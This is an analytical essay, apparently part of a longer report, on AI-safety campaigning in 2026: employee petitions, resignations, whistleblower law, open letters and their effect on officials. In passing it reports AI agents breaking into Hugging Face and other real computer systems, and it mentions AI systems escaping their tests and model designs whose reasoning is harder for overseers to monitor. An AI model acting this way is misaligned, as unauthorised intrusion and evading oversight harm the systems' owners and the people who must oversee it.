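On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create "technical and governance tools" that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

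The number of signatories rose from 1,134 at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) to 1,324 in a later count given by the software developer Simon Willison. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them that autumn, reports that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees.

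Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed the letter by the first evening. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and probably include many people in sales or administration, so the share of researchers who signed may have been higher.

The petition calls for governments to have the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but not for a ban or an immediate slowdown. As Mowshowitz points out, this let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. The signatories' comments differ widely. One OpenAI employee wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and another imagined that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. A third, also at OpenAI, signed but said he was not in favour of stopping.

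Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, complained that the petition understated what many experts believe. He pointed out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, officials would close it at once, and nobody would introduce the problem by praising the bridge's potential. His criticism is fair, but blunter wording would probably have attracted fewer signatures, a tradeoff facing any campaign that collects signatures from employees.

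Politicians soon took up the petitioners' vocabulary. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to "immediately establish" a mutually agreed framework for pacing. The lawmakers went further than the employees by telling the companies to start coordinating, whereas the petition had asked a government to prepare tools.

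### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Four days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He believed that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

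Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it pursues the goals its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Even Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (reported by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*), but he also published a plan to keep building.

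Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios, and paddo put the figure at 169 million on 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared it with Jan Leike's 2024 post on resigning from OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. These figures count how many times a post was displayed, so one person can account for several views. They also don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

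Coxon was only partly responsible for the attention, because the public was already uneasy. Lichtenberg points to opposition to data centres, which became a majority view in the United States in February and March 2026, months before Coxon resigned. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives more weight to the Hugging Face break-in, which had shown people a concrete example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime for a human. That would fit Keck and Sikkink's view that testimony and facts work best together.

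Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that a House Democrat wanted Congress to act "with urgency".

On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In his published testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) explained that he had resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely, and put the chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He had left more than two years earlier, so he could no longer describe OpenAI's current models from first-hand knowledge, and he quoted a recent statement by a researcher who still worked there.

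Jacob Coxon's inside knowledge of Anthropic was weeks old when he appeared before the New York City Council on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to testify while it considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reported that former insiders warned the council about losing control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. This helped campaigners by showing lawmakers that the companies had no agreed estimate to set against the warnings.

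These events suggest that Coxon helped put the danger on the political agenda, the first of Keck and Sikkink's five stages. The case that he changed any government's policy is much weaker.

### Employees who endorsed a ban

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Sanders was already preparing legislation to pause AI development when Coxon's post spread, so the resignation may have drawn attention to the bill but isn't why the bill exists.

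Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several people who worked at AI companies supported the bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, said he was not speaking for his employer. He thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, and that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future".

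For a prohibition campaign, these few endorsements are in one respect more valuable than the petition's 1,324 signatures, because Cerón Uribe and Scholz asked for a ban while working for companies whose plans it would disrupt. But the endorsements are too few to show that staff widely support a ban, whereas the petition does show that concern is widespread among them. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

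### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About a week after the bill appeared, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An early report, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), mentioned claims that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

The three published a letter on 8 October that they had sent to the bodies overseeing safety at OpenAI. In it Korbak and colleagues gave a separate account of each case:

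- **Korbak** was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while it was still writing them.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that senior staff knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
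- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

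Both sides agree that the dispute concerns how the researchers handled information, but they disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time. Outsiders can't tell which side is right about the rules without the investigation's findings. In 2024, OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a similar dispute. He said the main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing its confidential contents.

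Campaigners should be careful about presenting the three as martyrs for a ban. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise of access for outside auditors and to protect open discussion. Their only demand resembling a prohibition was that companies not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability, as long as safety depends on it. Monitorability is people's ability to detect what a model is planning, often by reading the reasoning it writes out. This demand is close to a red line, but it is much narrower than a ban on superintelligence.

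The letter also mentions a real leak to The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI was working on new designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and say the article undermined their own efforts to negotiate limits on such designs between companies. A disclosure can therefore help a public campaign while damaging less public work towards the same end.

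Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count the warnings that employees were too afraid to give. Campaigners gained a dramatic story in October, but if the claim is right, they may also have lost future witnesses.

### What the law protects

The law mainly protects the first of the four acts, disclosure, and then only when an employee takes the information to particular people.

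California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant American law because several of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident involving a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

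The European Union's AI Act relies on an existing directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for reports about AI developers. The directive's protections were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

The United States has no equivalent federal protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. Cappelletti reported in late September 2026 that Congress had so far done little to rein in the AI industry.

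The hardest case for these laws is a practice that is dangerous but legal, which is what worried the Right to Warn signatories. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco learns that her company will train its next model in a way that prevents anyone from reading its reasoning. No rule forbids this, but she thinks it could let a dangerous model go unnoticed.

SB 53 might protect Coxon, since a report about danger does not have to allege a crime. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes safety researchers but not pretraining researchers like her. She would also have to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 would not protect her if she went to a newspaper, a campaign group or an outside evaluator such as METR. The company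 could also argue that less readable reasoning is a general worry rather than a "specific and substantial" danger.

European law is broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the practice might be illegal under it. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules, and it protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest. The researcher could send the AI Office a report from California, but European law probably would not protect her job there.

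Grassley's bill, as introduced, fits her situation most closely. It would protect workers who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. She would still have to show that the danger was specific, and she would have no general right to tell the press.

The researcher is therefore safest if she reports privately to an official. But campaigns need public testimony, and American law gives much less protection to people who provide it.

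### Reasons to doubt the witnesses

The employees who speak out are likely to be the most alarmed. Nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed the petition on its first evening, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed with it, feared the consequences or hadn't seen it. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about the industry, adds that working at these companies can distort people's judgement. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he describes a "religious energy" among their staff, particularly Anthropic's. He accepts that they foresaw AI's progress better than most people, but doubts that this makes them right about what comes next. He thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks more seriously.

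Surveys of a wider group partly answer this objection, because they show that the fear is not confined to a few companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. But the survey set no deadline, whereas Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years, so he is considerably more alarmed than the typical respondent.

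Critics also objected that Coxon presented opinions as a warning. Forlini wanted documents, names and examples that regulators could act on, and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he revealed nothing that was not already public. Coxon's account supports this criticism. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but feared the race would force it to do so later. Similarly, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD classified his resignation as a "hazard", meaning a plausible future harm.

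This objection is largely right about Coxon but weaker against Hubinger. Hubinger is the head of alignment science at Anthropic, so when he says that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing the present state of his own work. Anthropic could refute him by publishing a plan. Nobody can check his 10% estimate, so his statement about the missing plan is better evidence for a campaign, although the estimate attracted more attention.

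Campaigners may also have shaped the story. Lambert notes that Coxon arranged an exclusive article with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and suspects that he asked AI safety groups to spread the post. Kokotajlo's interview on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination and believes that Coxon acted in good faith. Campaigns routinely prepare witnesses and time publication, which does not make the testimony false. Retelling is the greater danger. Keck and Sikkink warned that witnesses sometimes lose control of their stories as other people repeat them. Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers, urging them to "call for different conditions", and a campaign would need better evidence than his post to cite him as a supporter of its bill.

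*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours the largest firms. This suspicion is worth considering because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. However, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments banned superintelligence. His warning was therefore against his financial interest at both companies.

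Someone who resigns with a warning may gain fame or a job with a campaign group, so it is fair to ask for evidence. The theory that warnings are marketing is more plausible for the petition, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and their employees risked little by signing. The theory poorly explains the statements by Cerón Uribe and Scholz, who endorsed a bill under which some violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison.

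## Open letters and lists of signatories

The employees' petition was one of many public letters about AI between 2023 and 2026. Most people who signed the others didn't work for a frontier developer, so they revealed no secrets and risked little by signing. Campaigners still collected their names, because a list can influence officials even without new facts.

### How a list of names can influence officials

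Organisers can use famous signatures to inform or embarrass ministers, but they also hope to create common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The Future of Life Institute writes above the *Statement on Superintelligence* that it wants to create "common knowledge" that a "growing number" of experts and well-known people oppose rushing to build superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave almost the same aim for its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he signed for a similar reason.

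Suppose ten officials privately favour a ban on superintelligence, but each is afraid of looking foolish by saying so alone. Each might learn from a private survey that the others agree, but could still worry that the others hadn't seen the results and would stay silent. A public list of signatories reduces that worry, because officials who read it can assume their colleagues have read it too.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how to work out when this leads people to act, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Everyone in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Take two groups of ten officials:

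- In group A, the thresholds are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10.
- In group B, two officials have a threshold of 2 and the other eight have a threshold of 5.

At first, no official in either group speaks, because none is willing to go first. Then campaigners publish a letter signed by a few former ministers, whom the officials regard as peers. Each official counts these signatories along with any colleagues who have already spoken.

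| Former ministers on the letter | Officials who speak in group A | Officials who speak in group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

The letter has two names on it, which is enough for the two officials in group A who need two others to speak out first. That makes four voices, enough for the officials who need three and four. There are then six voices, and the chain continues until all ten officials have spoken. In group B the letter also persuades two officials, but the rest need five voices and can count only four. If one more former minister had signed, they would all have spoken too. Group B stops at two officials even though it is on average readier to speak, with a mean threshold of 4.4 against 5.6 in group A.

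A letter that seems to achieve nothing may have been only one signature short of persuading officials. Officials also differ in whose signatures they count. A minister who takes cues from other ministers may disregard 134,000 signatures from the public, but those signatures may impress a legislator worried about re-election more than a Nobel laureate's would.

Granovetter's model explains how a letter could work, but it can't show that one did, because nobody can observe officials' thresholds. It also leaves out signatories who put people off. A Democrat might be less willing to support a demand after seeing that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had signed it. A dramatic event such as the Hugging Face break-in could also lower everyone's threshold at once, so officials might speak out soon after a letter but not because of it.

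### The main letters and their counts

The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter of March 2023, the Statement on Superintelligence and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction and is behind Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 petition fronted by popular YouTube creators. Three research and policy groups organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

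| Text | What signatories ask for | Signatories at launch | Later count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | About 1,100 prominent people | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 | |
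| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations | Over 300 people and 90 organisations in 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A conditional ban on developing superintelligence | Over 800 prominent people | 134,015 by June 2026 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including a conditional ban on superintelligence | Over 100 people, plus organisations | 908 people and 313 organisations |
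| Team Human, 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | Creators with over 300 million subscribers | |

These numbers cover different groups of signatories. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted the leading figures backing the Statement on 22 October 2025. The institute then let anyone sign and reported more than 15,000 signatures that evening. Its October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000, despite the title. A later count of 71,390 included 5,000 from a parallel petition by Ekō, an online campaign group. Almost half of the 134,015 people who had signed by June 2026 therefore did so in about the first ten days, when news coverage was heaviest.

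The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accept only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", so its 300 names don't show that it is less popular than the Statement. Team Human's figure of 300 million is the least informative, because it adds up the subscribers of every creator who signed. This counts some viewers many times, and subscribing to a channel isn't the same as signing its owner's petition. The engineer Mark Rober's subscribers make up 83 million of the total.

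Open sign-up also lets people add false names. The Guardian reported that the 2023 pause letter at first listed people who hadn't signed, including Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared their support.

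### Serving leaders wrote their own text

Many of the politicians on these lists have left office. Eleven former heads of state and ministers signed the Global Call, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Seven former members of the US Congress signed the Statement. A few serving legislators signed the Global Call, including Brando Benifei, who helped steer the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament.

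Former leaders can speak more freely because they don't have to carry out what they demand, but for the same reason their signatures don't commit any government. In terms of the threshold example, serving leaders may not count them as peers.

Serving leaders eventually published their own text in September 2026, when the president of Finland released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an initiative he led with Norway's prime minister. It calls for compulsory testing before companies release models, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards, but not for any ban.

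*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) described the supporters as 22 countries. The original list has 22 people, but two are from Finland and one, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list at publication, although it stayed open to other leaders. A day later, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

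The leaders' text is still the best sign that the threshold idea applies to governments. Twenty-two senior politicians spoke together, though any one of them could have spoken alone months earlier. But the demand they chose would not stop any company from building superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' calls and listed what he thought they had left out, including licences for AI development, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

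### Company chiefs, Chinese institutions, unions and churches

The heads of AI companies sign warnings more readily than calls for a ban. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which required no action from them, according to *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Two years later, Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported that Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence, nor had anyone notable from their companies. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign the superintelligence statement, but they don't decide what their employers build.

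Mustafa Suleyman, a strange exception, signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists and the public agree to it. Four months before its launch, he had set up a team at Microsoft to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may believe that his project can meet the conditions, or he may like most of the 33 principles and disregard one. The institute's document states that signatories agree "with the spirit" of the principles, which makes it easier to sign without accepting every one.

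Prominent Chinese people and organisations have signed the Global Call. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed, as did Z.ai, a frontier developer that makes the GLM models. Campaigners can cite these names when an American official says that nobody in China would accept limits. However, the Chinese government has not signed, and neither have larger developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

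Unions and churches are most involved in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the declaration's supporters. The organisers wrote the text over several in-person workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. If Sikkink is right that trust between activists usually begins face to face, the 313 supporting organisations may be more useful to a campaign than many thousands of online signatures, and their members also vote, strike and lobby.

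The institute works hard to show support from both left and right. Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice all signed both the Statement and the Declaration. The threshold model suggests why this could help, since a Republican who ignores Rice's signature may still count Bannon's or Kim's toward the number they need to see before joining. The signatures have not persuaded Donald Trump, whom Bannon once advised.

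### What short wording gains and loses

The extinction statement is 22 words long in English, Team Human's is 24, and the Statement on Superintelligence is 30. A short text gives each reader fewer reasons to refuse. It also lets people sign while interpreting it very differently.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found this even with the much longer pause letter. They contacted its early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023), and relatively few were chiefly worried about a threat to humanity's survival. Many were more concerned about the pace of competition between companies, and many didn't expect a pause to happen. The employees' petition had a similar mixture of supporters, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of them "don't want a pause".

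Team Human's creators have even more varied motives. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cited the Hugging Face break-in, Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. A slowdown might help with all of these, but a law against misinformation would satisfy Hoyos and do nothing about AI systems that escape from their tests. An official who wanted to split the coalition could offer such a law.

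Signatories of Team Human's petition agree only to a sentence calling for a "global slowdown". On the petition's website, Team Human also proposes tracking the specialised chips that AI developers use and creating a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it joins calls for a conditional ban on smarter-than-human AI. A lawmaker who receives a signature can therefore tell that the voter wants AI to slow down, but not whether the voter wants a ban.

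The Statement would keep its prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The Pro-Human AI Declaration, from the same institute, uses "can be done" instead of "will be done". A government could therefore lift the Declaration's ban sooner, because scientists might agree that a careful developer could build a safe system long before they agreed that the actual developers would.

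A longer text isn't necessarily more precise. The pause letter named a model as the limit and set a minimum length for the pause, so anyone could check whether companies had complied. The Declaration covers much more and is in some ways vaguer. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, supported its "spirit". It attached a separate statement asking for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. The Declaration's many subjects give unions and churches a reason to join, but they also let each group decide which principles it cares about.

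### What experiments show about endorsements

There is more evidence about how experts' endorsements affect the public than about how they affect governments, and most of it comes from other subjects.

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This substantially corrected people's estimates of how far scientists agree and slightly increased their own belief in climate change and worry about it, but it did not directly increase their support for public action. AI campaigners would probably do worse with a list of names, because a list can't show what share of experts agree.

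Endorsements can also do harm. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told some Americans that the journal Nature had endorsed Joe Biden for president. Trump supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles about vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates. Endorsing a candidate is more partisan than signing a letter about a technology, but the result supports the institute's choice to recruit from both parties. It also suggests that scientists who back a bill supported by only one party may lose the trust of the other party's supporters.

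Organisers hope that an open letter will create common knowledge, and there is some evidence that a prominent public signal can change what people think others believe. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck (2017) found that Americans thought others supported same-sex marriage more after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling than before it, but their own attitudes did not change. A Supreme Court ruling has far more authority than an open letter, so a letter is likely to have a smaller effect.

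### What followed the letters

The March 2023 letter got a great deal of attention, which is success at the first of Keck and Sikkink's stages, but it did not change what companies did. No major AI company paused, and Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The extinction statement made a smaller demand, and there is better evidence that it influenced governments. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park about a week after the statement appeared. The statement can't be credited with the summit, since officials had been worrying about AI for months and could hardly have planned such an event in a week. But von der Leyen quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, which shows that it reached a serving leader who found it useful. Three years later she signed the leaders' call.

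The Global Call has led to workshops, and its organisers report holding six in five countries within six months, with diplomats from more than twenty countries taking part. They say the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, including loss of control, autonomous weapons and help with making weapons of mass destruction. This shared view of the risks could make a later agreement easier, but no government has adopted a new red line as a result.

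Within seven weeks of the leaders' call of September 2026, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026) cited it as groundwork. The *Paris Call* committed policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. This commitment could become a real change of procedure, but it is also further evidence that governments respond to talk of a ban by offering testing.

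The letters probably contributed to the leaders' concern. One reason the leaders' text gives is that "leading scientists and executives are warning" about the pace of development. But the text also mentions AI systems that had recently broken into real computer systems, and it appeared two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one letter.

A popular open letter can go years without achieving its main aim. About ten years ago, the Future of Life Institute collected 34,378 signatures on a letter against autonomous weapons, according to *FLI Open Letters*. That is more than the pause letter received, but states have still not opened negotiations on a treaty.

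### Whether letters take the place of action

Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* warned that the people behind the Global Call faced "an uphill battle turning words into action". Campaigners sometimes admit this themselves. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that a group including Nobel laureates issued the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in July 2026, and that its organisers recognised the declaration needed urgent follow-up.

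According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objected that the Statement on Superintelligence gave no details of how a moratorium would work and that carrying one out would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

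Alexander's answer is reasonable for an early letter, since few experts will spend years designing a treaty that nobody seems to want, but it gets weaker with each new letter. By autumn 2026, people had been signing statements of concern for more than three years, and another one adds little unless organisers do something new with the names.

Some campaigns are trying to get their signatures to policymakers. Team Human asks American signatories for a postal code so it can send each signature to the signatory's representative in Congress, and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the petition in Washington and Brussels. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) promises to take names in support of the Pro-Human AI Declaration to policymakers and executives, to give lawmakers a "political mandate". A representative who hears from enough constituents may start to worry about votes,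 which is material leverage. But signing takes only a few seconds, so representatives may assume that most signatories won't decide their vote on the issue.

Working with creators is a sensible way to reach those voters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million. But paid collaborations let opponents ask which creators are sincere.

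### Whether letters advertise the product

Some people suspect that AI companies play up the dangers of AI to make their products look powerful. This suspicion is strongest when a chief executive signs a statement that would require nothing of the company, as Altman and Hassabis did. It applies much less to the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit what several of these companies are openly trying to build and which their chief executives did not sign.

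Some campaigners distrust the companies but believe the warnings. These positions are consistent, because a company's motive for admitting a danger doesn't make the danger less real. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, argued in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't rely on "self-interested billionaires" but should accept that the technology is dangerous. She wanted strict regulation that would also hold companies responsible for harm they had already done.

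The open letter *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors and staff while it races to build self-improving AI and quietly weakens its safety pledges. Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who both want superintelligence stopped, signed it. So did Guillaume Verdon, a founder of a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Verdon and Soares agree that Anthropic is not what it claims to be but presumably disagree about what should happen next, so campaigners can't count every signatory as a supporter of prohibition.

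### Whether letters exaggerate agreement

A list of signatories doesn't show how many people refused to sign, ignored the request or never received it, so a letter could have 800 expert signatures whether most experts agree with it or disagree. In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, Fortune (2023) reported on AI experts who played down the danger, even though two of the three researchers often called the "godfathers" of AI saw a possible threat to humanity.

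On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives published a statement called "We Must Act Now", urging governments and businesses to prepare for a change that could be larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). An economist could expect no net change and still want governments to prepare for upheaval, but a reader who saw only the letter could easily think that economists agreed about the outcome.

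The organisers usually defend themselves by saying they claim only that a "growing number" of experts are worried. That claim is accurate, but they sometimes go further. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter said the Statement and its polling created "a powerful consensus opinion". Team Human's website says it joins "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" and links to the Statement. The institute's newsletter counted eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, and the best-known head of state, Robinson, left office in 1997.

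Exaggerating expert support is a particular risk for the Statement because its signatories make scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban. If campaigners treat a list of people who chose to sign as evidence of consensus against superintelligence, companies can later produce their own list in favour of it. To show consensus, either side would need to survey a random sample of experts and publish the number who declined to answer.

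## Names, images and stories in AI campaigns

Most of the people campaigners want to reach will first meet the issue through a phrase in a headline, a short film or a story about somebody's child, and few will read an expert report or study a list of signatories. Campaigners choose these names, images and stories to give the audience a frame, which is an account of what is wrong, who is responsible and what would put it right.

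### How a new name can create an issue

Keck and Sikkink argue that campaigners must show that a harm is neither natural nor accidental, identify who is responsible, and offer a credible solution.

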